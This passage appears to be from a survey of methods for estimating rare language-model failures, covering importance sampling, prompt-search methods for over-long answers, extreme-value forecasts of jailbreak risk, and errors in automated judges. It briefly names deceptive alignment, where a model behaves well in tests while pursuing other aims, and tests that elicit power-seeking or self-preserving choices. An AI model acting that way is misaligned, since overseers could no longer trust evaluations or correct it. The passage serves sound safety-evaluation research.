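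The second method tilts the distribution over whole inputs, sampling each input $c$ with probability proportional to $d(c)\,e^{s(c)/T}$. It does this with a Metropolis–Hastings chain that changes one token at a time. It can favour matching pairs because it scores the input as a whole. But the normaliser is unknown, so the method has to estimate it from the chain's own samples, and a strong tilt makes that estimate unreliable for the reasons given earlier.

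Wu and Hilton's alternative, activation extrapolation, records the model's internal activations on ordinary inputs, fits a probability distribution to them, and calculates how often the target would get the highest score under that distribution. It does not search for inputs that cause the event. The simplest version fits a normal distribution to the gap between the target's score and the highest score. A more complex version splits each recorded activation into two parts and pairs every first part with every second part. This turns 65,536 recordings into more than four billion artificial ones, but the result is correct only if the two parts vary independently.

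To compare the methods, Wu and Hilton used a loss that depends on the ratio of the true probability $p$ to the estimate $\hat p$:

$$\frac{p}{\hat p}-\log\frac{p}{\hat p}-1.$$

An estimate ten times too high gets a loss of 1.4, one ten times too low gets 6.7, and an estimate of zero gets an infinite loss. Both importance sampling methods did better than both versions of extrapolation. The recombining version of extrapolation did better than the simple normal fit, which barely beat giving the same answer for every token.

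Before scoring, the researchers corrected each method's systematic errors with a curve fitted to known probabilities. An analyst studying an event of unknown probability could not make this correction, so their estimates would probably be less accurate than the published ones.

Extrapolation has performed poorly but remains of interest because importance sampling has to find inputs that trigger the event. Suppose a model misbehaves only when the input contains the prime factors of a particular 600-digit number. No practical search would find such an input, but a method that analyses the model's internal workings might in principle detect the behaviour without one. *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models*, the Alignment Research Center's summary of its work, gives deceptive alignment as one motivation, meaning the possibility that a model behaves well in testing while pursuing other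 aims. So far, neither kind of extrapolation has come close to detecting such behaviour.

### A cheaper acceptance rule

In the Metropolis–Hastings version, every proposed edit requires a full run of the model to get the new score and a backward pass to get the gradients. *Optimizing Importance Sampling Methods for Rare Output Estimation in LLMs* (Cao, Betancourt and colleagues, AAAI workshop, 2026) presents a two-stage rule that avoids some of this work. The program first uses gradients to predict whether an edit is promising, then runs the full model only on edits that pass.

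This general technique, called delayed acceptance, keeps the right proportions if the second stage corrects for the first. Suppose an edit is predicted to make the text a quarter as probable under the tilted distribution, but actually makes it half as probable. The first stage passes the edit with probability 1/4, and the second then always accepts it. The first stage always passes the reverse edit, and the second accepts it with probability 1/2. The overall acceptance probabilities of the edit and its reverse are therefore in the ratio 1 to 2, as the true ratio requires. The chain accepts fewer edits than it would with the ordinary rule, so a poor prediction slows it down.

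On the one-layer model, the two-stage rule reduced running time by 16.4% with similar accuracy. If the chain used the saved time to run about 20% more steps, its random error would fall by roughly 9%. The rule also saved time on the two- and four-layer models. On GPT-2, however, both the original and two-stage chains gave estimates far from the reference values. Cao and colleagues suspect that the estimates were too low because, for events near 10⁻⁹, a chain limited to 2¹⁶ model runs rarely reached the event. Saving a sixth of the running time does little for a chain that rarely reaches the event.

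### Prompts made from random numbers

Eshra and colleagues applied the idea to full-length answers from much larger models. Their method, RARETRAP, needs only the model's answers, so it also works on commercial models. It begins with 200 random numbers from a normal distribution. A fixed transformation converts these into 40 points in the embedding space of a second model, the surrogate, which represents each token as a long list of numbers. Replacing each point with the nearest token gives a 40-token prompt. The model under test can act as its own surrogate.

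This construction gives every prompt a definite probability and lets a Markov chain move through the prompts in small steps, by changing the numbers slightly. The program then approaches the rare event in levels, as in the splitting methods described earlier:

1. Score the answers to 1,000 random prompts.
2. Keep the 100 prompts with the most extreme answers.
3. Start a chain from each of them and make nine random moves, accepting a move only if its answer scores above the cut-off.
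4. Repeat with the new set of 1,000 until at least a tenth of the answers pass the final threshold.

For GPT-OSS-20B, for example, the longest tenth of answers had at least 1,425 tokens. After one round of chains, 182 of the 1,000 answers reached the 20,000-token threshold, which gives an estimate of 0.1 × 0.182, or 1.82%.

Eshra and colleagues studied answers of excessive length and answers that repeat themselves. They measured repetition by

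$$1-D_2D_3D_4,$$

where $D_n$ is the fraction of $n$-token sequences in an answer that are distinct. The threshold was 0.99, which an answer reaches if only about 21% of its sequences of each length are distinct. The ten open-weight models always wrote their most probable next token, so chance entered only through the prompt. Some of the results were:

| Model | Over-long, own surrogate | Over-long, Qwen3-0.6B surrogate | Repetitive, own surrogate | Repetitive, Qwen3-0.6B surrogate |
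|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-reasoning | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Nemotron-Nano-9B | 54.5% | 0.93% | 57.5% | 1.8% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 30.5% | 1.8% | 48.5% | 6.4% |
| Mistral-7B | 1.9% | 9.0% | 2.7% | 7.4% |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.33% | 0.39% | 0.04% | 0.61% |

Many of these events are not rare. In 16 of the 40 tests on open-weight models, at least 20 of the first 200 answers passed the threshold, so the program stopped and reported the fraction that passed. The claim that the method works with "as few as 200 evaluations" refers to these cases, which used only direct sampling.

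The lowest estimates came from Claude Sonnet 4.6. At its high reasoning setting, about 3.4 prompts in 10,000 led to answers of 20,000 tokens or more. The run used 3,700 prompts. Direct sampling with that many prompts would produce about one such answer on average, and it would need up to about 100,000 prompts to reach the same precision. For GPT-5.4 the estimate was 1.3%. In nearly every over-long answer, the model used its whole token allowance on hidden reasoning and returned no visible text.

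In each of four tests, Eshra and colleagues averaged five runs and compared the result with an estimate from direct sampling. Every average fell within the direct estimate's 95% Clopper–Pearson interval. They claim accuracy only for the range of probabilities those tests cover.

Estimates from individual runs may be noisy. The estimate for Qwen3-14B rose from 0.39% to 0.76% when the length threshold went from 20,000 to 32,768 tokens, and the estimate for Nemotron-Nano-9B rose from 0.93% to 1.5% when its threshold went up to 100,000. An answer that passes the higher threshold also passes the lower one, so the true probability cannot increase if the prompt distribution stays the same. Either the estimates vary by a factor of nearly two between runs, or the random transformation that makes the prompts had changed.

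These tests also show how abrupt the event is. The intermediate cut-offs were usually a few hundred to a few thousand tokens, and the next level was the maximum length the program allows. An answer that fails to stop tends to continue until it reaches that maximum.

The choice of surrogate changes the results by up to two orders of magnitude because it changes the prompts. Most of the prompts are meaningless strings of characters from several scripts, which hardly anyone would type. Models often tried to decode them. One wrote that it was stuck and then kept writing until it reached the output limit, and another ended with thousands of lion emoji. Anthropic's safety filter blocked 73% of the initial prompts to Claude. Eshra and colleagues present the probabilities as a common standard for comparing models and warn against reading them as failure rates in real use.

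### Forecasting from a small set of prompts

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, measure $r(c)$ for a few hundred prompts and use the highest values to predict how high it will be among many thousands. Anthropic's summary for general readers, *Forecasting rare behaviors*, explains that with enough attempted jailbreaks (prompts designed to get past a model's safety training), one is likely to succeed, even if every attempt in a small test failed.

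For $n$ prompts, they distinguish the risk of the worst prompt, which is the largest $r(c)$, from the aggregate risk, which is the chance of at least one failure if each prompt receives one answer:

$$1-\prod_{i=1}^{n}\bigl(1-r(c_i)\bigr).$$

If each of a million prompts has a one-in-a-million risk, the worst prompt's risk is also one in a million, but the aggregate risk is 63%. Jones and colleagues also found in their data that the aggregate risk could be high even though no single prompt was dangerous.

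The forecast relies on extreme-value theory, which describes the largest values in large samples. Under fairly general conditions, the distribution of the largest value approaches one of three families, whatever the distribution of the individual values. One of them is the Gumbel family. If it applies, the logarithm of the fraction of values above a high level falls in a straight line as the level rises. Jones and colleagues transform each risk into a score

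$$\psi=-\log(-\log r)$$

and assume that the fraction $S(\psi)$ of prompts scoring above ψ satisfies

$$\log S(\psi)=a\psi+b$$

for high scores, with $a$ negative. They fit the line to the ten highest scores in the test set. Setting $S=1/n$ then gives the score that one prompt in $n$ should exceed, which is $\psi_n=-(\log n+b)/a$. (The paper prints the opposite sign for $b$, which doesn't follow from its own equation.)

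When the highest risk is written as a power of ten, the size of its exponent shrinks by a constant factor each time the number of prompts grows tenfold. Suppose one prompt in 100 has a risk above 10⁻⁸ and one in 1,000 has a risk above 10⁻⁶. The exponent has shrunk by a quarter, from 8 to 6, so the forecast is that one prompt in 10,000 has a risk above 10⁻⁴·⁵ and one in 100,000 has a risk above about 10⁻³·⁴, or 4 in 10,000.

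### How accurate were the forecasts?

For the main tests, a language model without safety training wrote 100,000 prompts for each of 19 questions about dangerous chemical and biological substances. Jones and colleagues used the tested models' next-token probabilities to calculate how likely the models were to answer with one particular sentence containing the dangerous information. This let them check forecasts without sampling billions of answers.

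They used test sets of 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the worst of 10,000 to 90,000 prompts. Overall, 72% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value, rising to 86% when 900 prompts were used to forecast the worst of 90,000. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, compared with 2.4 for a simpler method that fits a normal distribution to all the scores. Since 72% of the errors were below one order of magnitude, the other 28% must have averaged more than three.

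The method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the normal fit. Overestimating is preferable to underestimating in safety work, but this bias grew with the length of the forecast. Larger test sets helped, and with 1,000 prompts the average error was between 1.2 and 1.5 orders of magnitude.

A model can give away dangerous information in many ways other than producing a fixed sentence. In a smaller test, Jones and colleagues sampled 100 to 500 answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku for each of 10,000 prompts and counted those containing a keyword. The forecasts of the worst prompt's risk, on a scale from 0 to 1, were off by 0.17 on average, and were right 75% of the time about whether it would exceed 0.5. This test was more realistic but dealt with much higher probabilities, since the smallest nonzero rate measurable with 100 answers is 1%.

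They also tested whether system prompts, the standing instructions a developer gives a model, would lead it to choose power-seeking or self-preserving actions in multiple-choice questions. The average error was 0.05 on the same scale. They note that a model's choice between two written options may not match its behaviour in an open-ended situation.

### What would break the forecast

The straight line is an untested assumption about prompts. Jones and colleagues justify the Gumbel family partly by an analogy with the smooth curves that relate a model's training to its performance. The forecasts would be too high if the scores had a firm upper limit, because the line would bend, and too low if very high scores were more common than the Gumbel family allows.

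A separate group of dangerous prompts would cause a larger error. Suppose one prompt in 50,000 contains an unusual phrase that always triggers the failure. A test set of 1,000 prompts has a 98% chance of containing no such prompts, in which case the top ten scores won't reflect the failure. But 90,000 prompts have an 83% chance of containing at least one.

The forecast is also sensitive to its ten data points. In the numerical example, raising the one-in-1,000 risk threefold, from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵·⁵, would make the forecast for one in 100,000 six times higher. The method further assumes that future prompts come from the same distribution as the test prompts. People trying to cause a failure change that distribution by adapting their prompts to what has worked.

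Jones and colleagues ran no experiment with more than 500,000 prompts. They suggest that forecasts for billions require only slightly more extrapolation. That is true on a logarithmic plot, but nobody has checked whether the line stays straight that far.

### Better estimates for each prompt

Measuring $r(c)$ by repeated sampling takes a lot of computation, so Jones and colleagues suggested importance sampling for future work. Angell and colleagues have since used their altered copies to estimate the risk of each request in a test set this way. They applied extreme-value theory to the results and report accurate predictions of average and worst-case harm for requests outside the set. Their method replaces the fixed sentences with an automated judge that can recognise a harmful answer in any wording.

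They also found that harmless-looking changes to the wording of a request could alter its risk by several orders of magnitude. A precise estimate for one wording is therefore little help in predicting the risk of another, so some method of covering many prompts is necessary.

Pernice and Aranguri suggest that their extrapolation between models could cover an entire testing pipeline, such as an automated search for failures, but they have not yet tested this in an experiment.

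A forecast uses only the highest single-prompt estimates, so errors in the estimates can distort it. Suppose 1,000 prompts all have a risk of 10⁻⁴, and the estimates scatter around it with a standard deviation of half an order of magnitude. The highest estimate will typically be about 40 times too high. A line through the top ten would forecast a risk of between 1% and 2% for the worst of 100,000 prompts, more than 100 times the true value. A forecast can also be too low, because an altered copy that misses the main way the riskiest prompts fail may keep them out of the top ten.

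An analyst can reduce the overestimates by using the initial estimates only to choose the top prompts, then measuring those prompts again with fresh samples.

### When the judge makes more errors than the model

Wu and Hilton could see directly whether the target token came out on top, and Eshra and colleagues could count tokens and repetitions. Most harmful behaviour is harder to define, so researchers rely on an automated judge. If the judge catches a fraction $s$ of the harmful answers and wrongly flags a fraction $f$ of the harmless ones, the measured rate is

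$$sr+f(1-r).$$

Missed cases matter little on the scale of these estimates, unless the judge misses one kind of harm completely. A judge that catches half of harmful answers halves the measured rate. False flags distort the estimate much more. If the true rate is one in a million and the judge catches 90% of harmful answers but wrongly flags one harmless answer in 10,000, the measured rate is about 1.01 × 10⁻⁴, a hundred times too high, and 99% of flagged answers are harmless.

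The analyst could in theory subtract the false flags, but would have to know $f$ very precisely. To reduce the uncertainty in $f$ to 10⁻⁷, a tenth of the true rate, the analyst would need to run the judge on about ten billion answers known to be harmless.

Angell and colleagues sampled 10,000 answers to each Olmo-3-7B request, and for 82% of the requests their judge flagged none. If the judge was equally likely to err on any answer, its false-flag rate for Olmo-3-7B was at most about 2 in 100,000. That is low enough to measure events that occur about once in 1,000 answers. But it is more than 100 times the rate of 1.4 × 10⁻⁷ they estimated for one request to Llama-3.1-8B, so the judge's accuracy on other models could matter a great deal for estimates that small.

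Importance sampling can hide this error but does not remove it. Suppose the judge from the example scores 500 answers from an altered copy of the model that gives harmful answers half the time. The copy makes each harmful answer 500,000 times more common and each harmless one about half as common, so a harmful answer has a weight of two millionths and a harmless one has a weight of about 2. The judge flags about 225 of the harmful answers. There is a 97.5% chance that it flags none of the 250 harmless ones, in which case the estimate is about 9 × 10⁻⁷, close to the true rate. If it flags even one, the estimate jumps to 0.4%, which is 4,000 times too high. Averaged over many runs, the estimate matches the inflated rate that direct sampling would give.

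A false flag of this kind would be easy to find by reading the flagged answers with the largest weights, because a single answer accounts for nearly the whole estimate. With direct sampling, every answer has the same weight, so the analyst would have to read about 112 flagged answers to find each real one.

Forecasts across prompts need a further check, because judges probably make more mistakes on some subjects than on others. Suppose 1% of prompts lead to harmless answers that sound dangerous, and the judge wrongly flags 1% of those answers. In a test set of 1,000 prompts, about ten would be of this kind. They would take the top ten places, and the fitted line would predict how often the judge wrongly flags an answer. Before fitting the line, the analyst should read a sample of the flagged answers for each of the top ten prompts.
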